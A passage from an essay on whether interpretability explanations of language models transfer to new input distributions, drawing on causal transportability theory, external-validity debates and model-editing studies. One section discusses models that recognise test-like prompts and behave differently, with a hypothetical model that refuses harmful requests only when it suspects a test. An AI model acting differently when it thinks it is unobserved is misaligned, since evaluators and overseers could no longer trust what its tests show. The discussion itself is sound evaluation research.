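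Researchers have already used parts of this design. Huang and colleagues copied activity from shifted prompts into familiar ones to predict whether the model would answer correctly. In their reply on illusions, Wu and colleagues mention a study of how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task, with interchange accuracies of around 85% in tests outside the original domain. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes a measure of whether a model applies a consistent circuit, but uses it to assess the model rather than an explanation.

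The most interesting result would be an explanation that still predicts the ordinary output in a new environment but no longer predicts the effects of swaps. The model may be using different steps or storing the same variable in a different place. Finding the variable again with a new search in that environment would favor the second possibility. But the search could also succeed through a hidden pathway, and any explanation it produced would be new and need testing on inputs the search didn't use.

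## Transportability: when a result may be carried to a new distribution

Researchers can't always repeat an intervention in every environment. For example, a company might keep its users' prompts private but disclose how long they are and how well the model scores on them. Researchers would then have to infer what an intervention would do in deployment from experiments on other prompts. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study the general problem of when researchers can use an experiment in one population to compute a causal effect in another that they can only observe. If they can, the effect is transportable.

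Pearl and Bareinboim's main example is a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average. If people of the same age respond the same way in both cities, researchers can estimate the average effect in New York by weighting the Los Angeles effects for each age group by New York's age distribution.

This doesn't work for every variable that differs between the cities. Suppose the trial recorded language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency doesn't affect how people respond, but it is correlated with age, which does. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn language skills earlier, the overall effect from Los Angeles applies in New York without adjustment. If New Yorkers are older, it may not. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, so researchers have to know why proficiency differs between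 the cities.

### Selection diagrams and the formal criterion

Pearl and Bareinboim represent this knowledge in a selection diagram. The diagram is a causal graph that both populations share, plus a node, $S$, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism might differ between them. A variable's mechanism is the equation that determines it from its causes, together with the distribution of its noise. In the first example, $S$ points only to age.

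Each missing arrow in the diagram represents an assumption. For example, leaving out an arrow from $S$ to the outcome means assuming that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. If $S$ points to every variable, the two populations may have no mechanism in common, and experiments in one are no help in the other. The theory assumes researchers already have the background knowledge needed to draw the diagram.

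Write $P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x))$ for the distribution of the outcome $Y$ when someone sets $X$ to $x$, and mark the target population with an asterisk. The effect $P^*(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x))$ is transportable if the following data determine it uniquely in every model that fits the diagram:

- observations and experimental results from the original population
- observations from the target population

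Researchers can check this with the do-calculus, Pearl's three rules for rewriting such expressions. When the diagram implies the right independence, the rules let them drop an observation, drop an intervention, or replace an intervention with an observation. The derivation starts from $P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x), s)$, where $s$ stands for being in the target population. The effect is transportable if the rules can turn this into an expression in which no term contains both $s$ and a "do". Experiments in the original population then supply the terms with a "do", and observations of the target supply the terms with $s$. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, give an algorithm that finds a formula whenever one exists, and they prove that the effect isn't transportable when the algorithm fails.

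### Reweighting subgroup effects

The simplest formula averages the effects in subgroups $z$ by how common each subgroup is in the target:

$$\begin{aligned} P^*(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x)) &= \sum_z P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x), z, s)\,P(z \mid \mathrm{do}(x), s) \\ &= \sum_z P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x), z)\,P^*(z). \end{aligned}$$

The first line is always true. The second line drops $s$ from the first factor, which requires that, within a subgroup, the outcome of the intervention doesn't depend on which population a case comes from. In the diagram, $Z$ and $X$ must block every path from $S$ to $Y$ once we delete the arrows into $X$. Pearl and Bareinboim call such a $Z$ "S-admissible". The second line also drops the "do" from the other factor, so the intervention must not change which subgroup a case belongs to.

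Suppose that ablating a component of a language model lowers its score by 0.8 on short prompts and by 0.2 on long ones. In the audit data, 90% of prompts are short, so the average drop is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74.$$

In deployment, only 30% are short, so the formula gives

$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.38.$$

This correction is valid only if prompt length accounts for every difference between the two sets of prompts that affects the size of the drop. Other differences may make the prompts harder, as long as they lower the score equally with and without the component. *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population* (2022) points out that this condition is weaker than requiring the outcomes themselves to match.

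Every kind of prompt in deployment must also occur in the audit. *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) states this condition for patients in a trial. If the audit has no prompts over 5,000 words, there is no measured effect to reweight for them.

Percentage drops need more care. Suppose the full model scores 1.0 on short prompts and 0.4 on long ones, and ablation removes 80% of the score on short prompts and 50% on long ones. If 30% of deployment prompts are short, the weighted average of these percentages is 59%. But the average score falls by 0.38 from 0.58, which is a 66% drop. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) shows that researchers can transport such measures if they also know the target's outcomes without the treatment. Deployment logs contain this information because the deployed model runs without ablation. *Causal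 inference under transportability assumptions for conditional relative effect measures* (2024) covers the equivalent medical case, in which everyone in the target population receives the control treatment.

Researchers also have to decide which measure they expect to stay the same. If the full model scores 0.9 instead of 1.0 on short prompts in deployment, ablation might still lower the score by 0.8 points or by 80% (0.72 points), but not both.

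The intervention must not change which subgroup a prompt belongs to. If a tester groups prompts by the activity of a later component, for example, ablating an earlier component can move a prompt to a different subgroup. The weights then have to be the subgroup frequencies that would occur in deployment under ablation, which may not be available from ordinary logs.

Running more audits and averaging their results doesn't remove the need for these conditions. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, describes the usual way of pooling studies as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". He proposes instead taking from each study only the parts of the effect that transport to the target, then combining them.

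### When reweighting by length can't help

Suppose that the component copies words from earlier in the prompt, so ablating it matters on short prompts only if the answer has already appeared. The selection diagram then has a second path from $S$ to the score:

$$S \to \text{length} \to \text{score} \leftarrow \text{ablation}, \qquad S \to \text{answer appears earlier} \to \text{score}.$$

In the audit, the answer appears earlier in 80% of short prompts. Ablation lowers the score by 1.0 on those and by nothing on the other short prompts, which gives the average drop of 0.8. Let $q$ be the corresponding share in deployment, and suppose the drop on long prompts is always 0.2. The average drop in deployment is then

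$$0.3q + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.3q + 0.14.$$

This is 0.38 if $q$ is still 80%, but it could be anything from 0.14 to 0.44. If nobody recorded whether the answer appears earlier, and the full model scores equally well either way, the researchers can't determine $q$ from the audit or the deployment logs. Reweighting by length can't fix this, because the effect on short prompts has changed. The researchers need a new measurement. If they record, for both sets of prompts, whether the answer appears earlier, they can group by this as well as by length, and the formula works again.

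There is some evidence that simple labels leave out differences of this kind. *TinySQL* (2025), which studies models that turn requests into database queries, reports that the effects of copying activations between runs varied significantly even among prompts of the same class.

### Changed inputs and changed models

When the weights are frozen, $S$ can point only to features of the input, and ablating a component has the same effect on a given prompt in the audit and in deployment. If an average effect fails to transport, the tester must have grouped together prompts that differ in some relevant way, or the audit must have lacked some kinds of prompt. Finer groups can help with the first problem, but if every prompt is its own group, the results can't be used to predict effects on new prompts. A tester who has both the deployment prompts and the model's weights can avoid the problem by running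 the ablation on those prompts.

Transportability must also be established separately for each intervention. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examined attention heads that seemed to have a clear role. Disabling them hurt performance, restoring their activity on the same prompt recovered it, and probes could read the relevant information from them. These results did not imply that copying the heads' activity into a different prompt would carry over the same computation. Reweighting ablation results can't establish whether it would, because copying activity between prompts is a different intervention.

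Fine-tuning trains a model further on new data, which changes its weights. The arrows from $S$ then point to every component of the model whose weights may have changed. If fine-tuning changed only the last layer, a given prompt still produces the same activations in the earlier layers, so findings about those activations still hold, but findings about how they affect the output may not.

Bareinboim and Pearl's simplest example of an effect that isn't transportable shows why watching the new model's ordinary behavior may not be enough. In a version adapted to a network, a component $X$ copies an input $U$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The original model outputs $X \text{ XOR } U$, which is always 0 in ordinary runs because $X$ and $U$ match. After fine-tuning, the output is always 1. The new model might be computing the opposite of $X \text{ XOR } U$, or it might be ignoring both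 $X$ and $U$. If $X$ is set to 1, a model computing the opposite outputs 1 on half of the inputs, while a model ignoring both outputs 1 on all of them. Telling these possibilities apart requires an intervention on the new model, because no experiment on the original model and no number of ordinary runs of the new one can do so.

Carrying a finding to a separately trained model is riskier still, because every component may differ. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared three models with about a billion active parameters on completing a sentence with the right name. All three got it right almost every time, but a different type of attention head was most important in each. The paper recommends finding the circuit from scratch in each new model.

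Comparing average effects therefore doesn't show whether the mechanism has changed. The table extends the prompt-length example to a fine-tuned model.

| Model and prompts | Drop on short prompts | Drop on long prompts | Share of short prompts | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, audit | 0.8 | 0.2 | 90% | 0.74 |
| Original model, deployment | 0.8 | 0.2 | 30% | 0.38 |
| Fine-tuned model, deployment | 0.6 | 0.8 | 30% | 0.74 |

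Between the first two rows, the average falls by almost half although the model is the same. In the third row, the average returns to its audit value only because two changes cancel out. The component now matters four times as much on long prompts as it did before. Someone who compared only the averages would wrongly suspect that the mechanism changed in the second row and would miss the real change in the third.

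The same is true of explanations, because agreement is also an average over inputs. In an earlier example, an explanation's agreement fell from 96% to about 70% only because unusual inputs became more common. A tester who knows the agreement on each kind of input can calculate this fall in advance. A fall to 70% then reveals no new fault in the explanation, since its errors on unusual inputs were already known. A fall to 50% would mean that inputs within a group differed in a relevant way, or that the model had changed. For explanations that make some errors, premise 1 is more plausible if it concerns agreement within well-chosen groups rather than overall agreement.

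### Predicting where a model edit generalizes

A model edit is a small, targeted change to a model's weights, usually meant to replace one fact with another. A good edit should also change whatever follows from the new fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) gives the example of moving Rome from Italy to France, which should also change the country where the Colosseum stands and the language people speak in Rome. Edits often fail to change such related facts.

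Joshi and colleagues argue that these failures are predictable results of unexamined assumptions about transportability. They ask whether transportability criteria could predict, before anyone edits the model, which prompts an edit should generalize to, and whether researchers could design editing methods whose effects transport. They pose both as open research questions and don't test them.

In these terms, the edit is the intervention, the answer is the outcome, and the populations are sets of prompts. Researchers usually measure the effect on the edited statement and its paraphrases, but want to know the effect on questions that combine the new fact with others. Reweighting can't estimate the second effect, because the original set contains no such questions. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that infinitely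 many models could fit the edited statement perfectly and still give different answers to every other question. Any prediction about those questions therefore needs an assumption about how the edit works inside the model.

The editing method MEMIT shows how such an assumption could help. It changes how certain layers respond to the model's internal representation of the subject, such as a person. That representation is present whenever a prompt mentions the person, so we might expect the edit to affect unrelated questions about the same person more than the same question about other people. Ye and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. On other questions about the subject, the edited model ranked the inserted answer above the correct one 73% of the time, compared with 2% before editing. On the same question about other subjects, the figure rose only from 10% to 18%. This fits the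 proposal, but the failure was already known, so the result doesn't show that the proposal can predict new ones.

Predictions based only on the type of prompt are less promising. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used nine methods to insert facts such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", then asked the models to complete the negated sentence, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The table shows how often the edited Llama-3-8B models still gave the inserted answer.

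| Dataset | Inserted answer given to the negated sentence |
|---|---|
| ZsRE | 83–89% |
| Multi-Counterfact | 67–77% |
| MQuAKE | 52–65% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 4–8% |

Some of these answers may not be due to the edit, because a model that still treated the language as French could correctly say that it is not English. Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but the last dataset is a clear exception on this test. When they instead inserted a negated statement and then asked for the plain one, the models gave the inserted answer 34% to 56% of the time on that dataset. A diagram that marked only whether a prompt contains a negation would not have predicted such large differences between datasets.

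How a question is asked also matters. Ye and colleagues asked edited models questions that require two facts, using an ordinary chat format, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for consistency with the new fact. With the editing method ROME, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 65.8, compared with 6.4 before editing. In 81% of its correct answers, the edited model first worked out the edited fact and then used it to reach the answer. The edit may succeed because the model's reasoning turns an unfamiliar question into two familiar ones, the first of which resembles the edited statement. If so, the effect of an edit could transport to any new question that the model breaks down this way. But the edited model also answered some questions correctly without showing any steps, and 24% of all its answers scored zero.

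A prediction would also have to account for how researchers make the edit. Ye and colleagues lowered MEMIT's learning rate, which controls how large a step it takes when searching for a new internal representation. The edits succeeded just as well on the target facts but affected other prompts much less. This change worked better than an established variant of MEMIT with constraints designed to address the same problem. A diagram of the unedited model can't capture this difference, because the two edits change the weights in different ways.

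An existing measure called GradSim comes closer to what Joshi and colleagues want, although it doesn't use selection diagrams. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) defines it for two facts $x$ and $y$, with questions $q_x$ and $q_y$ and answers $a_x$ and $a_y$:

$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\left(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x), \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\right).$$

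Each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights $\theta$ would most increase the probability of that answer. Researchers can calculate how similar the two directions are before making an edit, and if they are similar, editing one fact will probably affect the other. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), which uses the same kind of measure, notes that close links between facts help when both need compatible changes but cause conflict when they need different ones. Researchers can therefore use GradSim to estimate which facts an edit will affect, but not whether the model's new answers about them will be correct.

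Selection diagrams may also need to become more flexible. Standard diagrams compare each variable with the same variable in the other population, but a model answering a question that combines two facts may use one mechanism twice, or use it at a different point in the computation. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) extends the theory to such cases by marking whether each pair of positions in the original and target processes shares a mechanism. It treats these marks as a starting guess and searches over alternatives. This suits language models better than assuming that researchers already have the right diagram.

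## The external-validity debate and the problem of knowing the target

Transportability theory assumes that researchers know where two populations might differ. Social scientists and philosophers have argued for decades about how researchers can get that knowledge, and how much an experiment is worth without it. Shift tests raise the same problem. A tester chooses a small sample of shifted datasets, finds that an explanation agrees with the model on all of them, and wants to conclude that it will also agree in deployment, which is the target.

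### Internal and external validity

In 1957 the psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished internal from external validity, and social scientists still use the distinction. Campbell and Stanley later gave it a standard form in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in a particular experiment. External validity concerns the populations, settings, treatments and measurements to which the effect generalizes. Campbell and Stanley thought that nobody can interpret an experiment that lacks internal validity, and that the question of external validity can never be completely answered.

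They also listed threats to each kind of validity, and some apply to shift tests. One threat to internal validity is a change in the measuring instrument or the scorers. Suppose a second model reads a text explanation and predicts what the first will do. If this reader is worse at French than at English, agreement will fall on French prompts even if the explanation is equally accurate in both languages. Another threat is selecting extreme scores. A tester who tries 20 shifts on small samples and reports the worst will probably see a smaller drop when repeating that shift on new inputs. Other threats, such as subjects growing older or more tired, don't apply to a model with frozen weights.

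Campbell gave internal validity priority because, as Cook and Shadish (1994) explain in *Social Experiments*, it is of little use to find the limits of a relationship that may turn out not to be causal. The psychologist Lee Cronbach considered this priority parochial because, in his experience, many people who shape policy will accept more doubt about whether a relationship is causal and care more about where it applies. Cook and Shadish cite evidence against this view of federal policymakers, but they had none about state or local ones.

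Cronbach also introduced a notation for what a study covers, with letters for units, treatments, observations and settings. The table applies this notation to a shift test that adds typos to prompts. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's messages.

| Notation | Meaning | Example from a shift test |
|---|---|---|
| utos | The particular cases studied | 500 English questions with added typos, scored for agreement under one system prompt |
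| UTOS | The categories these cases represent | English questions with typos, under similar system prompts |
| *UTOS | Categories that clearly differ from those studied | Long conversations in which users share files |

Going from the first row to the second requires a representative sample. Going from the second to the third, which is what Cronbach meant by external validity, requires a reason to think the differences don't matter. Testing another 5,000 questions with typos would help with the first step but not the second.

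### Supporting factors

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that a cause contributes to an effect in a new place only if the right supporting factors are there too. For example, paying families to take their children to a clinic can't improve the children's health if the clinic has closed. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials*, apply this to randomized trials. They adopt a scheme in which several clusters of factors can each contribute to an effect, but only if every factor in the cluster is present.

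Write $\theta(w_i)$ for the treatment's effect on person $i$, who has supporting factors $w_i$. The average effect in a group of $n$ people is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta(w_i).$$

Suppose the payments raise a health score by 10 points for children near a working clinic and have no effect on the rest. If 90% of the children in the trial live near one, the average effect is 9 points. In a region where only 20% do, it is 2 points. Perfect randomization in the trial would not change this, because randomizing who gets the treatment does not affect how common the supporting factors are elsewhere. Deaton and Cartwright conclude that a trial shows that a treatment worked somewhere, and that concluding "It will work here" takes a lot of other evidence.

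They also deny that external validity is a property of a study's design, except in the rare case where the design ensures the sample represents the target. Whether a result holds elsewhere depends on facts about the other place, and evidence for those facts has to come from outside the study. In *What's successful extrapolation*, Khosrowi similarly complains that the literature has largely treated external validity as a property of designs or estimates.

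This applies to calling an explanation "robust" because it passed a shift test. Take the explanation that a model refuses whenever a request mentions weapons, and suppose the model does this only when its system prompt includes a safety policy. A tester tries ten shifts, including translations, typos and new topics, but uses the same system prompt throughout, and the explanation passes all ten. In deployment, other companies write their own system prompts, and the explanation fails for the many that omit the policy. The ten results were correct, but they all depended on a supporting factor that the tester never varied. The three-step explanation of how GPT-2 completes sentences also depended on such a factor, since it worked only when exactly one name appeared twice.

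### Whether stating the assumptions is enough

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that the literature on external validity mostly lists threats and rarely states the conditions that would justify a transfer. They suggest this is because listing threats seems prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism of it.

Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, agrees with Deaton and Cartwright that trials deserve no special status, but is puzzled that they don't use the formal theory for combining evidence from different populations. Deaton and Cartwright had objected that transferring a result requires a complete and correct account of the causal structure, the knowledge trials were supposed to make unnecessary. Pearl replies that the two tasks need different knowledge. Randomization deals with the reasons some people take a treatment and others don't, which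 researchers may know nothing about. Transferring a result requires accounting for differences between populations, which researchers may understand well, partly because they have some control over whom they recruit.

Pearl also points to the proof that the theory is complete. If the theory shows that a transfer needs some assumption, no other method can avoid that assumption without adding a different one. Critics therefore can't reject the theory just because its assumptions are too strong.

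Deaton and Cartwright recommend the theory with two reservations. First, researchers who use it must know where the populations differ and also that the other relevant mechanisms are the same, because every arrow they leave out of a selection diagram assumes this. Second, a completeness proof establishes which facts must hold for a result to transfer, but it gives no reason to believe that they do. The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests, since Pearl offers a way to work out which assumptions a transfer needs, and Deaton and Cartwright want evidence for each of them.

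With a frozen model, it is much easier to support the important assumption that the same mechanism operates in the test and in deployment. The same weights process a given input in both settings, so the tester doesn't need field studies and only has to check that the deployed system is the one that was tested. The company might have compressed the weights to save memory, for example, or changed how the system samples its answers. The tester also has to treat everything the model receives as part of the input, including the system prompt and any documents the software adds.

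Assumptions about groups of inputs remain hard to justify, because short prompts in deployment can differ from short prompts in the test even when the model's weights are the same.

### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel describes a more basic difficulty, the extrapolator's circle, in the book *Across the Boundaries*. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, reviews the book and its main examples. The argument runs as follows:

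1. Extrapolating from a studied system to a target is worthwhile only when researchers can't learn what they need by studying the target directly.
2. The extrapolation is justified only if they know that the two are alike in the respects that matter to the causal claim.
3. To know this, they must know how the causal relationship works in the target.
4. If they know that, they already know whether the claim is true of the target.
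5. So whenever an extrapolation is justified, it is unnecessary.

One response is to reject premise 2 and assume that the systems are alike unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, accepts that this works for a few very large effects. For example, researchers can conclude without a new trial that parachutes would also protect people with unusually fragile bones. But Trott points out that, as a general rule, this assumption oddly lets researchers extrapolate more freely when they know less about the two systems, because they are aware of fewer differences.

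Steel instead rejects premise 3. In comparative process tracing, researchers work out the steps from cause to effect in the system they can study, then compare that system with the target only at the stages where a difference is likely and would affect the conclusion. A late stage can be especially informative. If a cause works through $A$ and then $B$, and any important difference at $A$ would also show up at $B$, checking $B$ is enough.

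Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons that some molds produce. They caused cancer in rats but not in mice, and testing them on people would be unethical. Researchers instead compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified the poison extremely effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rats, a product of the poison also attached to DNA and caused a particular kind of mutation, which researchers found in human cells too. They concluded that the rat was the better model for humans, without tracing every step from the poison to a human tumor.

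### Objections to comparative process tracing

Reiss objects that the method requires too much knowledge. Biologists often accept a causal claim long before they understand the mechanism, even in animals they can experiment on. Social mechanisms are even harder to understand, as Steel acknowledges. Researchers must also know where differences are likely. If they overlook a stage that differs, carefully comparing the others can mislead them.

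A late stage is also a safe check only if every important earlier difference passes through it. If $A$ also affects the outcome by a route that bypasses $B$, the two systems can match at $B$ and still differ in the outcome. The comparison itself can also introduce differences. Some of the aflatoxin evidence comes from comparing cells in living rats with human cells in a dish, and Trott notes that a skeptic might want to see rat cells in a dish as well.

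Another problem is that researchers have nothing to compare when they predict the effect of a policy that hasn't been introduced in the target, because its later stages haven't happened there.

These objections show that the right partial knowledge of a target may be unavailable. They don't restore premise 3, because the aflatoxin case shows that partial knowledge can support an extrapolation, even if it doesn't settle the question by itself.

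In a neural network, the stages are hidden activations, which researchers can record. Someone who doubted the three-step explanation of GPT-2 could have started with the attention heads that detect repeated names, checking them on a few prompts in which both names appear twice. This would have revealed the problem before anyone measured agreement on a large dataset, but they would have had to suspect that repeated names might be a problem.

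The objection about bypassing routes is particularly serious for language models, because most of them add each layer's output to its input and pass on the sum, which lets information skip a stage. Recording a stage can't establish that the model uses it, so a tester who wants to compare the steps themselves needs to intervene as well as record.

### Starting from the target

Reiss thinks the whole framework of external validity encourages bad reasoning. In this framework, researchers first establish a claim about a system that is easy to experiment on, then ask how far it extends. Reiss argues that this indirect approach makes sense only if experiments are reliable enough to make up for the uncertainty of extending the claim.

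A simple calculation makes the point. Let $q$ be the probability that the claim is true of the studied system, and $r$ the probability that it is true of the target if it is true of the studied system. Let $p$ be the probability that the best direct study of the target can give the claim. Reiss recommends extrapolating only if

$$rq > p.$$

With $r = 0.85$ and $p = 0.7$, $q$ must be above about 0.82. This is slightly unfair to extrapolation, because a claim can be true of the target even if it is false of the studied system. If the chance of that were 0.3, the total probability at $q = 0.82$ would be

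$$0.85 \times 0.82 + 0.3 \times 0.18 \approx 0.75.$$

Researchers can also combine both kinds of evidence. But Reiss is right that extrapolation adds a second source of error, which even a very rigorous experiment can't remove.

Reiss would start with a hypothesis about the target and ask what evidence it needs. Patterns that researchers should expect if the hypothesis is true support it directly, and patterns that are incompatible with other explanations of this direct evidence support it indirectly. The hypothesis is better justified when researchers have ruled out more of the relevant alternatives, especially the important ones.

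Animal experiments can directly support a hypothesis about humans even if the animals aren't a good model of humans. Every known human carcinogen that researchers have adequately studied in animals has caused cancer in at least one species. If a substance causes cancer in humans, we should therefore expect a positive animal result, but that result alone doesn't justify concluding that the substance causes cancer in humans. Animal results can also make a hypothesis more specific. Vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, gave mice and rats a very rare liver cancer. Researchers then found the same cancer in exposed people, and its rarity made other causes unlikely.

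This account fits shift tests well. Passing a test directly supports an explanation, because a faithful explanation should usually pass tests within its scope. Results that a rival can't account for support it indirectly. In the toy model, making B independent of A ruled out E1, the claim that the model outputs B. It didn't rule out E2, which has the right input but the wrong steps, so E3 was still only partly justified.

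Starting from the target also changes which tests seem worth running. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an explanation predicts when a model will refuse its doctors' questions. A tester who starts from the target would ask for a sample of those questions instead of measuring agreement on an existing set of shifts, such as translated trivia and misspelled news articles. If the hospital can't share the questions, the tester would try to learn which of their features could make the explanation fail.

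### Where the analogy with populations breaks down

The extrapolator's circle is much easier to escape with a frozen model than with a human population, because researchers can copy the model, rerun it on the target inputs and inspect every activation. When those inputs are available, the circle doesn't arise, since the tester can study the target directly instead of extrapolating.

Testers still have to extrapolate to inputs they can't get, either because the inputs are private or because they don't exist yet. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, treats "temporal validity" as a form of external validity and argues that knowledge can decay when the things under study change quickly. Users' requests change even when a model's weights are frozen, so an explanation that matched the model on last year's requests may fail on this year's.

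Rare inputs present a similar problem. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 random requests from deployment and finds no disagreement between the explanation and the model. With 95% confidence, the true rate of disagreement is below about 0.3%. If the model handles ten million requests a day, that still allows up to about 30,000 disagreements a day, and they could all involve one important kind of request.

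Deployment can also change the inputs. Steel discusses a Malaysian village where a new irrigation project allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first everyone benefited. Then landowners found that renting harvesting machines suited the new schedule better than hiring laborers, and the poorest villagers lost wages. The project had changed the economic arrangements its early success depended on. Similarly, if a company announces that its model refuses requests that mention weapons, some users will start describing weapons without naming them. Such requests will become more common, and they may be the ones on which the explanation is wrong.

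### When being tested changes behavior

Two of Campbell and Stanley's threats to external validity concern reactivity, in which studying people changes how they behave. Taking a test before a treatment can change how people respond to the treatment, so the results may not apply to people who never took the test. The experimental setting can also affect behavior. Reiss mentions the Hawthorne effect, in which people act differently because someone is observing them.

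Unless the surrounding software saves memories, a frozen model carries none between separate runs, so an earlier test can't influence a later one as it might with a person. Earlier questions can influence later answers if the tester asks them all in one conversation, because the earlier questions are then part of the input.

The effect of the setting is a bigger concern, since current language models often treat their input as a possible test. An artificial name, an unusually neat scenario or a familiar style of question may be enough to trigger this. In a frozen model, any resulting change in behavior is a response to features of the input, so this is a form of distribution shift. It is unusually hard to detect because these features can be present in every dataset the tester makes.

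Suppose a model refuses harmful requests only when the prompt looks like a test, and an explanation claims that it refuses all harmful requests. In the original data, 98% of the harmful prompts look like tests, so the explanation agrees with the model 98% of the time. The tester translates the prompts, adds typos and changes the topics, but just as many still look like tests, so agreement stays at 98% under every shift. If only 5% of harmful prompts in deployment look like tests, agreement there is 5%.

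To expose this error, the tester has to vary the signs of testing separately from the harmfulness of the request, for example by writing the same request with and without those signs. This is difficult because a change that makes a scenario more realistic may alter other things that affect the answer. A model's written suspicions are useful for choosing prompts, but they aren't enough to show that suspicion affects behavior. A model may mention that a prompt looks like a test and then give the answer it would have given anyway, or it may react to the signs without mentioning them.

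Replaying real inputs avoids the problem, which is an advantage over research on people. If the tester copies a deployment input exactly, including the system prompt, earlier messages and any results from software tools, the model can't distinguish the copy from the original and will produce the same output, or the same probabilities over outputs. This works for one response at a time. If the model does something in the replay that it didn't do originally, such as opening a different file, the tester has to invent the file's contents, and from then on the model is responding to an artificial situation.

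Replay is also impossible for events that haven't happened, such as a model's first chance to cause serious harm unobserved. The forum commentary on Karvonen and colleagues' study recommended looking inside the model in such cases. A tester could try to find the activations that represent suspicion and suppress them, then check whether the explanation still predicts what the model does. The result would depend on finding the right activations and suppressing them without disturbing anything else.

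## Designing a shift test and reading its result

Even with the right inputs, a tester can choose, score or count them in ways that let a bad explanation pass. The tester can avoid most of these mistakes by deciding a few things before running the model. One example of an explanation to test is that a model refuses whenever a request mentions a weapon.

### Fix the explanation and its scope

Before looking at any shifted data, the tester should write down the explanation, its scope, the shifts to try and the largest drop in agreement to attribute to noise. The scope should be a condition that can be checked from the input alone, such as "single requests in English". A text explanation also needs a fixed rule for turning it into predictions. For example, "mentions a weapon" might or might not cover kitchen knives, so the tester has to settle this with a list or fixed instructions for whoever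 reads the explanation.

If an explanation's scope isn't fixed before the test, its author can turn every failure into an exception, for example by deciding that kitchen knives aren't weapons only after the model answers a question about them. The usual signs of this are exceptions that match the failures one by one, and agreement with the model's behavior that drops again on new inputs.

Trying many explanations on the same data causes a similar problem. If each of 20 spurious explanations independently has a 5% chance of passing a shift test by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content, because they made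 many comparisons without correcting for the number. Psychologists responded to problems like this partly by preregistering studies, which means recording hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data. Testers can likewise record their explanations and analysis plans before collecting test data.

### Write down the rivals and find inputs that separate them

One rival to the weapon explanation is that the model refuses any request for help hurting someone. Suppose the two explanations make the same prediction on 96% of the audit data, because most of the requests that mention weapons also ask for such help. A random sample of 300 requests would contain only about 12 where their predictions differ. Even if the weapon explanation were right every time, its rival would score about 96%.

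The tester can instead write 150 harmless requests that mention weapons, such as one for a museum label for a sword, and 150 harmful requests that don't, such as one asking how to tamper with someone's brakes. The two explanations make opposite predictions on all 300. The tester can confirm this before running the model by comparing the predictions. If they rarely differ, a tie will result from the choice of inputs, and the tester will learn little about the explanations.

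The sword requests and the brake requests need separate scores. If the model refuses all of them, each explanation scores 50% overall, which could look like random behavior. The separate scores would show that the weapon explanation is right about every sword request and wrong about every brake request. This suggests a new explanation, that the model refuses if either condition holds.

Hu and colleagues describe a neuroscience experiment that distinguished rival explanations in this way. While a mouse waits to make a movement, a motor area in each half of its brain shows activity that predicts the movement. Each half might sustain this activity alone, the two might back each other up, or each might need the other. When experimenters briefly silenced the area in one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. The first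 result could mean that the silenced half recovered by itself, but the second suggests that the other half had restored its activity.

The list should also include an input-equivalent rival, as a reminder to plan an intervention inside the model. Inputs chosen to separate known rivals may miss errors nobody thought of, so part of the test should be a random sample from the target distribution, if one is available.

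### Score agreement with the model

Suppose a model answers 80% of the shifted questions correctly. An explanation that always predicts the right answer agrees with the model 80% of the time, while one that also predicts the model's mistakes agrees 100% of the time. If the tester scores them against the right answers instead, the worse explanation gets 100% and the better one gets 80%. An explanation that outperforms the model, as the certified circuits did on shifted images, is a warning sign. Such a circuit scores above 1 on the faithfulness scale that Rai and colleagues use.

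Checking only whether an explanation predicts the model's top answer can miss other errors. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja studied explanations of an image classifier's last layer. Each explanation consists of concepts, which are directions in the activations, and an importance score for each concept. They built a perfect explanation from the layer's own weights, then replaced the importance scores with random numbers. The altered explanation still picked the network's top class 97.5% of the time, but its class probabilities had an error of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester should therefore decide in advance whether the explanation is meant to predict the top answer or the class probabilities.

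### Include controls

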